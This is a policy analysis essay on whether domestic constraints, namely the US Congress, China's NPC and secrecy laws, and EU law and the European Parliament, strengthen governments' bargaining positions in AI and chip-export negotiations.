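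Trump's public remarks suggest a different approach. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would stay out of trouble while the two of them were in charge. A negotiator who relied on tied hands would instead stress how little he controlled. Trump has also repeatedly suggested letting Chinese carmakers into the American market, which both parties in Congress oppose. He did so before the May summit, when he could have offered that access in exchange for a Chinese concession.

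Legislators have been more direct, but they have mostly addressed Trump. Before the May summit, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, advised him not to sell China the best American technology. Such advice shows Beijing where legislators stand, but that isn't the same as a negotiator citing their position as a limit on what the United States can concede.

The constraint is visible enough that an attentive reader in China can name the legislator and the committee involved without being told. *中期选举民主党大胜，国产AI可能是直接受害者* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that Chinese AI developers could be the direct victims of the Democrats' victory. It expects Elizabeth Warren, who wants to stop all Nvidia AI chip sales to China, to chair the Senate committee that oversees export controls. She could then investigate BIS, summon Huang and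 influence appointments. This is one commentator's view, and Chinese negotiators may see things differently.

American officials used to maintain that export controls were a matter of national security and therefore not open to negotiation, which is the kind of principle Schelling thought a commitment should rest on. In April 2025 the administration announced a ban on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it reversed the ban a few months later and went on to allow the H200. Khawam describes this as treating the controls as "a flexible instrument of trade policy". This has weakened the national security argument, because American negotiators who say a chip control is not negotiable will have to explain why earlier ones were.

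### Chips: a softer president and a harder Congress

Chips clearly meet the first of the five conditions for leverage, because Trump wants a deal on them more than Congress does. The January rule and the bills that followed show this. So does the 2025 fight over the GAIN AI Act, which came before the talks, as some of the evidence should.

The second condition, that Congress can block the deal, is much weaker. The AI OVERWATCH Act would strengthen it by requiring the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a sale of chips like the H200, and by letting Congress pass a resolution to stop the sale. The president could veto the resolution. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for 50 years, but none of the roughly 300 resolutions its members have introduced has stopped a sale.

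Legislators get more from the informal stage before the notice. If a committee leader objects to an arms sale, the State Department usually waits until the two sides have settled the matter. But the executive can ignore this custom, as it did in February 2025, when it formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite an objection. Khawam doubts that a similar custom could develop for chips, since the administration opposes the very idea of the bill.

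The act would go much further for the most advanced chips, forbidding exports to China altogether and giving the president no power to make exceptions. The limits that define these chips would stay fixed for at least two years after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. Xi could check this constraint by reading the law. The ban would protect the United States from a bad bargain over these chips, but only by preventing Trump from offering them in return for anything, including Chinese limits on training.

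A constraint from Congress could improve the terms Trump gets only if it left him something to sell. Suppose Congress allowed exports of H200s only to countries that let American inspectors check where the chips were. Trump could then tell Xi that China could buy the chips if it accepted inspections, and not otherwise. This is Putnam's "kinky" win-set, in which one deal is certain to pass but one slightly worse for the United States is not. The 42–2 vote shows that the committee wanted more control over exports, but it doesn't show what China could do to win the members over. Some of them would probably say that nothing could. Banks said in June that he hoped the United States would "never send" its AI chips to China.

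China also has to want the chips enough to make concessions for them. Beijing has restricted imports of the H200, and in November about 600,000 of them were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Some analysts think this is a bargaining tactic, because Chinese developers are short of computing power. Whatever the reason, the restrictions weaken a threat to withhold chips.

The terms have not visibly moved in the Americans' favour. The US government tightened its controls in November, which gave critics in Congress part of what they wanted. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight as part of the background to the rule, so Congress may have influenced it. The scandal over Megaspeed and the dispute between Bessent and Lutnick could explain the timing just as well. The tightening is not itself a concession from China, so the rule would support the conjecture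 only if China now offered something to have it relaxed.

That could still happen. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the US-China trade truce expires on 10 January. If China makes an offer, it will matter whether American negotiators say Congress would object to a lower one.

### AI limits: when the president is the reluctant one

The positions are partly reversed on AI limits. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw both AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Neither proposal has become law. Reason magazine described both in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence'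 Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

Trump, who opposes robust regulation and new guardrails, would accept fewer deals on AI limits than these legislators would. Suppose limits run from 0 (none) to 100 (a complete halt). If Trump will accept nothing above 10 and Sanders wants at least 80, Trump will reject a limit of 30. He might tell Xi, perhaps truthfully, that the Senate would never pass it, but the Senate would not be the reason for his refusal, so the first condition for leverage is not met.

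The supporters of a ban can't make Trump negotiate either. They would have to pass their own law over his veto. If they did, the effect on talks with China would depend on how the law dealt with China. In the 100-point example, suppose the United States has banned further development at home regardless of what China does, and China would get 40 points by carrying on alone. The two sides then maximize x(60 − x), where x is the American share, and the United States gets 30 instead of 50. China would concede less in the talks because the law would already have given it most of the American restraint it was bargaining for.

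Supporters of a ban could reject the 40 points. If superintelligent AI is as dangerous as they believe, China would gain nothing by building it alone, and the split would stay at 50–50. Opponents of a ban think that whoever builds it first will gain an enormous advantage. A ban's effect on bargaining therefore depends on which of these views the Chinese leadership holds.

Congress could avoid the problem with a conditional law, under which the American limits would take effect only once China had accepted equivalent ones. The United States would then give up nothing if talks failed. A demand for equivalent limits is also easier to defend than a specific number because it rests on a principle. The Senate took this approach before Kyoto, and it carries the same risk now, that China might refuse and leave both countries without limits.

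Some legislators might be harder to satisfy than Trump. Mast has described the competition with China as an "indefinite race". A senator who shares that view could accept an incident channel but reject any cap that applied to American companies, or any Chinese inspector in an American data centre. Supporters of a treaty would have to win over some senators who want strict limits and some who distrust any agreement with China. Both groups might welcome stronger inspection in China, but Beijing would presumably want the same access in return, and the senators who distrust China would probably object to that.

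This might matter more under a later president. The AI Futures Project proposes an agreement in 2029, after Trump's term ends. A president who wanted such an agreement would face at least some senators who would reject it, and could use their opposition as bargaining leverage, as Schelling described. By then China would have seen two presidents withdraw from agreements, including the Paris and Iran agreements, so it might ask for a Senate vote itself. That would make the constraint real, but China would also be asking for proof that the deal would last, and might concede more to get it.

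### How united Congress is

Jessica Chen Weiss, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that the "so-called consensus on China has broken down" and that both parties increasingly want a less hostile relationship. The Star, which quotes her, also reports that two bipartisan delegations had visited China within nine months. In April, 23 per cent of Americans had a favourable view of China, 6 points more than a year earlier. David Meale, a former American diplomat in Beijing, agrees that the public is tired of confrontation but expects any softer policy to face opposition from a "deeply institutionalised Washington consensus on China risk".

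They may both be right, because legislators can want calmer relations with China and still oppose selling it advanced chips. The 42–2 vote is evidence of their views on chip sales, but poor evidence of how the same people would vote on an AI treaty, which would also restrict China.

Party loyalty is a better reason to doubt the constraint. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* described in 2025 how Republicans who were normally tough on China stopped short of challenging Trump over chip sales. A spokesperson for Senator Banks said he "trusts the president's judgment". Republicans also did nothing when Trump repeatedly ignored a law that required the sale or closure of the Chinese-owned app TikTok. Beijing would have had good reason then to think that Congress would complain and give way. In 2026, however, Banks and Warren planned to introduce a Senate version of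 the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Trump's AI adviser had criticized.

The number of bills is also a poor guide to what a Democratic Congress would do about China. Zhang counted 365 bills and resolutions that mentioned China between August and December 2025, about 7 per cent of all those introduced. Republicans sponsored 337 of them and Democrats 28. Zhang attributes the gap partly to Republican control of both chambers and partly to Democrats concentrating on the budget and other domestic matters.

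Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expects more oversight because the party will chair the committees. Control of the committees should also make it easier to bring chip bills to a vote and harder for the White House to have them removed from the defence act, as it did in 2025. Democratic leaders have less reason than Republicans had to spare Trump embarrassment, so a clash over chips is now more likely. But Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, notes that Trump keeps his veto, so a chip bill still needs many Republican votes.

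The election could also weaken the American position apart from its effect on ratification. Huxiu's commentary attributes part of the Democrats' success to public anger about data centres, and predicts that some states will approve new ones more slowly, delaying American AI without doing it lasting damage. But if China expected the American lead to shrink anyway, it would lose less by waiting and have less reason to accept limits now.

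## China: central control and the claim to be constrained

An American president who blames the Senate can cite public votes, but Xi Jinping has no such opponents to cite. In March 2018, China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2, with three abstentions. The standard expectation is that foreign governments will dismiss any claim that such a leader's hands are tied, because he could overrule whoever was tying them.

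How much this weakens the claim depends on how much Xi would lose by overruling them. Suppose China's ratifier insists on 60 of the 100 points. If Xi can overrule it without losing anything, the two sides split the points equally, as they would with no ratifier. If he would lose 1 point, he still overrules it, and China gets 50.5. If he would lose 3, the best deal that involves overruling the ratifier leaves each side with a net gain of 48.5, and the product of those gains is 2,352. The product at 60–40 is 2,400, and the Nash solution picks the deal with the highest product, so China gets 60. But if Washington could make one final offer, it would need to give China only a little over 3 points, because Xi would still come out slightly ahead after losing 3 by overruling the ratifier.

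Senior colleagues are one possible source of such costs. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that in many dictatorships other members of the elite can punish a leader who backs down, much as voters can in a democracy. She made an exception for personal dictatorships, where the elite depends on the leader. Xi has held power for longer than his recent predecessors and has removed many senior officials, so China now looks more like a personal dictatorship than it did in 2008.

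### How China approves treaties

The National People's Congress's *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990) gives the decision on important treaties to the Congress's Standing Committee, a smaller body that meets throughout the year. The committee must approve treaties on peace, borders and extradition, any agreement that conflicts with Chinese law, and any that the parties have agreed to ratify. Other agreements need only be approved by, or filed with, the State Council, China's cabinet.

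The AI dialogue and the incident channel probably belong in the lighter category. A cap on training would need a Standing Committee vote if it conflicted with a Chinese law or if Washington asked for ratification. The NPC has included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, but has published no official draft. If a Chinese AI law barred foreigners from inspecting models, any treaty that allowed such inspections would need the Standing Committee's ratification.

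There seems to be no recorded case of the Standing Committee voting down a treaty. Premier Li Peng said in August 1991 that China agreed in principle to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and legislators approved it that December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pact Gets OK of Lawmakers* (1991). The committee has also voted to join the Arms Trade Treaty, as Wendy Wu reported in the South China Morning Post. It approved the High Seas Treaty in October 2025, according to Caixin's *China Ratifies U.N. High Seas Treaty* (2025).

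The committee can attach conditions when it ratifies a treaty. CECC's *NPCSC Decision on Ratifying the "UN Convention on Corruption"* records that it opted out of a clause sending disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, as the convention allowed. Its members have also refused the government on a domestic bill. In April 1999 a road-tax amendment to the highway law fell one vote short of the majority it needed, though the committee passed it that October.

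Some treaties do stall before ratification. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. In 1999, two weeks after the US Senate rejected the treaty, the Chinese negotiator Sha Zukang said China's ratification was "only a matter of time" and that American approval would help, The Independent reported. In 2003 a Chinese ambassador promised that the government would do its utmost to have the National People's Congress (NPC) finish the ratification procedure soon, according to Dawn. About a decade later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the treaty was before the NPC and China would never be the obstacle to it. In 2021 China Daily still listed China among the countries that hadn't ratified it.

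An opinion article in China Daily (2014) blamed American behaviour for the NPC's hesitation and said that China would certainly follow if the United States ratified. On that view, the NPC's long deliberation reflects the leadership's wait for Washington, not the stubborn legislature that this record could suggest. The government also controls what the committee sees, because a treaty gets there only when the State Council refers it. Human Rights Watch (2013) complained that China still hadn't ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights 15 years after signing it in 1998.

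Chinese officials have cited the National People's Congress (NPC) as the reason for the delay in ratifying the nuclear test ban treaty. But they did so after the treaty's text was final, when citing the NPC could no longer win them better terms.

Chinese diplomats face a more useful limit. Under the 1990 law, the State Council normally decides on China's draft of a major treaty before the talks, and any major change has to go back to it. A Chinese negotiator who claims to have no authority to concede is often telling the truth, and the other side can read the rule. The limit doesn't apply when Trump talks to Xi, who can settle the matter himself, so American negotiators have a reason to save difficult points for a summit.

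### Letting people protest

The best case that Chinese leaders can tie their hands comes from the China specialist Jessica Chen Weiss. In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013), she argued that they do it by allowing protests against a foreign country. Such protests get harder to stop the longer they last, and the crowds can turn against the government, especially if it makes concessions while they are in the streets. Allowing a protest therefore makes concessions riskier, while stopping it early shows the other side that Beijing wants to be free to settle.

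Weiss compared two crises with the United States. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The Chinese government let students march on American diplomatic buildings, which they pelted with stones. In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, whose pilot died. This time the government kept students off the streets and released the American crew after 11 days in return for a letter that said "very sorry" twice. Weiss took the 1999 protests as a sign of resolve and the suppression of protests in 2001 as a sign that Beijing wanted to protect its relations with the new Bush administration.

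The two cases show how a government without elections might create a constraint that foreigners can see. They are weaker evidence that the constraint improved the terms. The United States apologized and paid compensation in 1999, but it had bombed an embassy by mistake and had good reasons to do both anyway. Beijing also decided which protests could happen. If it allows protests when it already intends to stand firm, that intention explains both the protests and the firmness. The same problem arises with the referendums that EU governments chose to call.

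Survey experiments can separate these, because the researchers decide what each respondent reads. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), by Weiss and Allan Dafoe, reports two such experiments in China, about territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of the government's inaction if it had explicitly threatened force. So Chinese leaders can face audience costs similar to those elected leaders face. But respondents approved of vague tough talk even when the government took no action. They also approved more of restraint when the government said that China would succeed later.

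In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese respondents to judge a government that had escalated a territorial crisis and then retreated, and they varied how it explained the retreat. Some explanations reduced disapproval, including appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation and citing a United Nations offer to mediate. A leader who can reduce public disapproval in this way has a weaker claim to be constrained by it.

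Both studies used online surveys, which tend to miss older and rural people, and respondents may hesitate to criticize their government. This caution should affect every version of the story about equally, so the differences between versions are more reliable than the overall level of approval. Neither study measured what a foreign government would concede.

Public opinion would probably bind China less in AI talks than these results suggest. The respondents were thinking about territory, which Chinese schools and state media have taught them to care about for decades. There is no sign of comparable anger about AI, and a limit on computing power seems unlikely to provoke protests. Public opinion might matter more if a deal involved inspectors. Weiss and Dafoe found that reminders of China's past mistreatment by foreign powers raised approval of the government, and state media could easily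 describe American inspectors in a Chinese data centre as a return to that era. But Washington would know that the Chinese government had started the campaign itself.

### Secrecy laws, the army and foreign inspectors

Secrecy laws give China more convincing grounds for refusing inspection. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. China also broadened its counter-espionage law in 2023 and its state secrets law in 2024. These two laws could cover much of what an inspector would want to see, such as training records, customer lists or the layout of a data centre. A manager at an AI company who handed these over without permission could go to prison.

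These laws tie the company's hands, but they constrain the leadership less because officials can give the permission. In a dispute over auditors, for example, China cited secrecy and sovereignty for more than a decade to stop American regulators from inspecting the Chinese firms that audit companies listed in New York. In 2020 the US Congress passed a law that would expel those companies from American stock exchanges after three years without inspections. In 2022 Chinese regulators proposed to relax their confidentiality rules for audits and signed an agreement on inspections. American inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn and reported complete access for the first time.

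Both governments could point to a statute in that dispute, and China gave way. Its leaders could relax their own rules, while the American regulators could not ignore an act of Congress. China's economy was also weak in 2022, and its companies needed foreign investors, which may have mattered more. Shortly before the agreement, five large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York exchange, so Beijing may have protected its most sensitive papers by putting them beyond the inspectors' reach. It couldn't do the same under a cap on AI training, because the cap would achieve little if the most secret data centres were exempt.

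China has also accepted international inspectors in its chemical plants since it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Secrecy is therefore a reason to expect hard bargaining over where inspectors go and what they may copy, but it doesn't show that inspection is impossible.

The army is the domestic actor most likely to object to an AI agreement, but outsiders have to infer its views. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, reports that leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions in such talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He expects the Chinese government to treat any limit on its AI as arms control. He also thinks the government has never experienced anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, after which Washington and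 Moscow took only nine months to agree on a hotline and a partial test ban.

McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Joe Biden, writes that the Americans sent technical experts to the 2024 AI talks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He also argues for much tighter chip controls, so he is not neutral, and a Chinese participant might describe the talks differently. Still, his account is consistent with China's long refusal to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons with the United States.

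If he is right, the army is a poor candidate for a ratifier in Schelling's sense, because the political leaders share its distrust and would refuse the same terms without it. There is also little sign that the generals could overrule Xi. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. Generals could still hide a facility or mislead inspectors, but that would make China a less reliable partner without giving Xi any leverage.

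### What China has said about AI in 2026

Chinese officials have said little in public about what they would refuse, and they have blamed no one at home in their published statements. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Xi, during his September visit to Washington, called for continued dialogue, joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI and a people-centred approach. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that three days after the visit ended, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the relationship should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" and the UN should have a central role in governing AI.

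China's stated position on human control is older, and the United States has agreed to part of it. In 2024 Xi and Biden declared that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In October 2026 the commerce ministry used similar language about AI in general, saying that its draft export controls would help keep AI under human control. Schelling preferred principles to numbers, but a principle binds a negotiator only if some possible deals would violate it. Negotiators could claim that almost any agreement, strict or loose, keeps AI under human control. Weiss and Dafoe's results suggest that Chinese citizens would be unlikely to punish a leader for interpreting such a vague phrase generously. American negotiators could even quote it to argue for inspections.

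Reciprocity is more demanding. It gives Chinese negotiators a reason to reject inspectors unless the United States accepts Chinese ones, and that demand would cause the most trouble in the Senate. China can insist on reciprocity without claiming that anyone at home would block a deal.

Chinese officials often explain a hard line as a response to American actions. In July 2024 the foreign ministry suspended arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. In August 2026 the commerce ministry tightened controls on exports of drone parts to the United States, among other measures, and said American actions had left it no choice, according to *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), from the Japanese trade-security centre CISTEC. This is a way to appear unable to concede while holding the other side responsible. It also shows the other side what to change, as a good "kinky"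 win-set does.

Judged by the five conditions, China's position on AI gives almost no support to the conjecture. The first condition requires a leader who wants a deal more than some domestic actor does. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in China Daily, welcomed the dialogue because it meant a "green light from the top in China". He is describing a system in which officials wait for Xi, and there is no public sign of anyone holding Xi back. The Standing Committee could formally block a treaty, as the second condition requires, but it has no record of doing so against the leadership's wishes.

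The third condition is that the other side believes in the constraint. McGuire writes throughout about what "the Chinese government" wants, as if it were one person, and American officials who think the same way would dismiss a claim about opposition in Beijing. If the claim were true, dismissing it could hurt both countries, just as A and B got no deal when B doubted that A's ratifier was strict. An American president can prove such a claim more easily because Congress debates and votes in the open.

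Some deals would satisfy the fourth condition, since both governments have already accepted a dialogue and an incident channel. Training limits are much less certain. McGuire thinks China will not accept meaningful ones while it believes it can catch up. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data. The fifth condition cannot be assessed yet, because neither government has published an earlier draft of the September agreements that would show which side changed its position.

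China's alternative to a deal probably affects its bargaining position more than anyone's veto. Before the May summit, McGuire put China about eight months behind the United States and proposed tighter chip controls to widen the gap to 18 months or more. In October, China Daily cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmarks, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and benchmarks can make a follower look closer than it is. But a leadership that thinks it is catching up can hold out for better terms even if nobody at home opposes a deal.

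Beijing has also negotiated on AI alongside trade. China's commerce ministry placed the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side in that round, and the official summary in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains one sentence on AI. Combining the two subjects makes it easier for China to ask for chips in return for AI limits, but by Schelling's argument about adding a second subject to a negotiation, it also makes a claim of tied hands harder to sustain.

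### Are the draft export controls a constraint or a bargaining chip?

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. At first glance they resemble the American chip laws that limit what Trump can offer. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, a measure of size, could need a licence, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). Two leading Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, are above that size.

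The draft is milder than it sounds. It doesn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology that is already public, and companies that release models openly would get automatic licences.

The controls would bind Chinese companies. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Nvidia could stop shipping chips that its government had cleared for sale, but there is no sign of a Chinese developer resisting in a similar way. Officials discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July, and the ministry says it considered the main companies' views.

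China's technology export controls would not bind Xi. The commerce ministry told reporters that it and other departments draw up the list of controlled technologies under the Foreign Trade Law and adjust it as technology develops (凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The NPC has no vote on what is added or removed. The American equivalent is the November rule on remote access to chips, which Trump can trade away, unlike the investment limits in the defence act.

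China has suspended controls of this kind before. On 9 October 2025 it announced broad new restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Trump and Xi met in South Korea three weeks later, and China suspended the restrictions for a year.

The same list of technologies also played a part in the dispute over TikTok. In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business, the ministries added recommendation algorithms to the list. ByteDance could then truthfully say that it needed Beijing's permission to sell. The deal that closed in January 2026 let ByteDance license the algorithm instead of selling it. ByteDance's case fits the Schelling conjecture fairly well, although Trump's own wish to keep TikTok running had weakened the American position. The Chinese leadership used the listing as leverage and gave its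 permission when the overall terms suited it.

The ministry described the October draft of the AI controls as a routine revision and said it "does not target any specific country, region or entity", according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026). At a June press conference published by MOFCOM (2026), by contrast, the ministry openly described new restrictions on ten American organizations as a response to Washington's blacklisting of Chinese companies. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted by Chan, however, saw the October draft as a response to Western rules on technological sovereignty. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), said such lists stop other countries from "cherry-picking" China's best technology.

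The ministry's explanation deserves some weight, because the controls would give China little leverage over the United States. The US government has little interest in importing Chinese software that writes malicious code, and American users would keep their access to Chinese models. The draft is more useful in dealing with other countries. The ministry promised easier exports for capacity-building and technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, so the controls give governments a reason to join.

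In talks with Washington, they might matter most for inspection. The ministry says it judges each case by whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. An inspector who took home part of a restricted model, or ran tests on a copy abroad, would probably meet that test, and a Chinese company could refuse on those grounds. This is an inference, since no Chinese official seems to have made the argument in public. If one does, the Americans can ask for an exemption for inspectors, and the ministries could add it to the list without consulting the NPC.

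## The European Union: enacted law and parliamentary consent

The European Commission negotiates for the EU on most AI matters, but it can't change the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, on its own. It needs a majority in the European Parliament and the agreement of the member governments, who vote in the Council. Chinese ministries, by contrast, can rewrite their export controls without asking the legislature. The EU therefore looks closer than the United States or China to Schelling's example of an executive whose position a statute has already fixed.

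### The mandate and the veto

The European Commission needs the Council's permission to negotiate a treaty, and the Council can attach instructions. The Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) sets out how the EU joins an AI treaty once the talks end. The Parliament must first consent, because it shares the power to make laws on the subject, and the Council then decides by qualified majority. That usually means 55 per cent of the governments, representing 65 per cent of the population, so no single government has the veto that each had over the Amsterdam Treaty.

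The Parliament has used its veto to get better terms from the United States. In February 2010 it rejected, by 378 votes to 196, an agreement that gave American investigators access to records of European bank transfers. The two sides reopened the talks, and five months later the Parliament approved a version that required the EU's police agency, Europol, to check each American request. The first agreement shows what the European governments had accepted before the Parliament objected, so this case fits the conjecture well. The gain may have been smaller than it looked, because inspectors found in 2011 that Europol was approving requests too vague to check.

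The AI Act adds a second constraint. The Parliament and the Council took more than three years to agree on it, and it came into force in August 2024. The Commission can't amend the Act, but only the Commission can propose an amendment, so the Act constrains it less than it first appears. The Commission can also soften the law without amending it. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the Act leaves it unclear when a system counts as high-risk, and that the Commission's guidelines could settle this.

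### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The EU first used the Act in negotiations at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU. The negotiations produced a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Canada and Japan took part as observers.

The European Commission asked for a mandate in August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal. Its draft instructions, set out in the *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022), nevertheless called for a convention fully compatible with the proposed Act, "taking into account future developments in the legislative process". This meant asking other countries to fit the treaty to an unfinished law. The Commission also wanted the convention to cover both companies and public bodies, and to let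 EU countries keep applying EU law among themselves.

The member governments agreed in November, but gave the Commission a narrower mandate than it had asked for. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022) limited the mandate to matters on which only the EU can make treaties, and stated that national security remained each country's own responsibility. It also allowed the governments to revise the instructions during the talks. A foreign negotiator told that the mandate ruled something out could therefore ask the Commission to seek a revision.

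Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reports that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had the mandate, so serious negotiation began only in spring 2023. The delay annoyed other delegations, but it gave the EU time to settle more of its own law first. Hoxtell draws on seven interviews, including one with a Commission representative and one with a government participant. The Council of Europe keeps governments' positions confidential, so no official record can confirm who argued for what.

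The biggest dispute was over whether the convention should cover private companies. The first public draft covered AI used by both public bodies and private companies. American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf. President Biden could give orders to federal agencies and their contractors, but Congress had passed no general AI law. The negotiators argued that the United States could sign only if the convention left out other companies, except in countries that opted in. This is the clearest recorded case of a government using a domestic constraint as an argument in talks about AI.

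Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the Americans. The Commission opposed the exemption and then offered a compromise, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*. Under the compromise, the convention would cover companies by default, but countries could opt out.

The final text is closer to the American position. Each country must address the risks from companies' use of AI, but it can either apply the convention's obligations to those companies or take "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova points out that these measures can be voluntary. The Commission did win a requirement that each country declare its choice when it ratifies.

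The two sides swapped roles on national security. The Americans wanted the convention to cover it, partly so that governments such as China's couldn't join while exempting their security services. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because the member governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act as well. The Americans eventually accepted that the Europeans would not change their position.

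| Subject | EU position | US position | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| companies working for public bodies | covered | covered | covered |
| other companies | covered unless a country opts out | covered only if a country opts in | each country chooses and must declare its choice |
| national security | not covered | covered | not covered |

In both disputes, the side that wanted fewer obligations had a constraint at home and largely got its way. That fits the conjecture, but the constraints may not have been the reason. The British government supported the American position although it had a parliamentary majority and could have passed a law to regulate companies. Its reluctance suggests that the Americans, too, may have been unwilling rather than unable. An American refusal to sign would also have been a considerable loss for the Europeans, because many EU governments, including the German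 and French ones, thought that wide participation mattered more than a demanding text.

The AI Act may even have made the EU more willing to make concessions. European companies would have to obey the Act whatever the convention said, so a weak convention would not lower standards in Europe. Hoxtell reports that European negotiators accepted a looser text partly for this reason. In 2025 the Commission proposed that the EU declare, when joining, that it would apply the convention's principles to companies through the AI Act. This would commit the EU to what its own law already required, without a similar commitment from the United States.

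The Commission did protect the Act. The convention's final text lets EU countries keep applying EU law among themselves, and its definition of AI matches the Act's. The match is weak evidence of European influence, though, because both definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose mostly rich members include the United States. The Act's most distinctive feature is that it sorts AI systems by level of risk. Early drafts of the convention also had risk levels, but the negotiators removed them.

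The American signature has also turned out to be worth less than the Europeans hoped. Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify the convention under Trump. The European Parliament consented to the convention in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

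### Digital rules in the trade dispute

The EU was trying to get others to accept limits in the convention talks and to keep its own limits in its trade dispute with the Trump administration.

In July 2025 Trump and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, made a trade deal in Turnberry, Scotland. The EU would abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods, and the United States would cap its tariffs on most European exports at 15 per cent.

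The Commission maintained that the EU's digital rules were not open to negotiation. The Americans objected mainly to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest technology companies treat their competitors and customers, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms to deal with illegal content. The joint statement the two sides published in August 2025 mentions neither law. In it, both sides committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU promised not to introduce network usage fees, which would have made large online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic.

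Four days later, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European ministers in Brussels that they would have to change their approach to digital rules if they wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. The Commission again refused to link its digital rules to tariffs. According to Stan (2026), in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*, the dispute was unresolved almost a year after the deal, and Washington was still tying further tariff relief to how the EU enforced the DMA and the DSA.

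The AI Act drew less pressure from American officials. In spring 2025 they objected to a code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can comply with it. The Commission published the code anyway that July.

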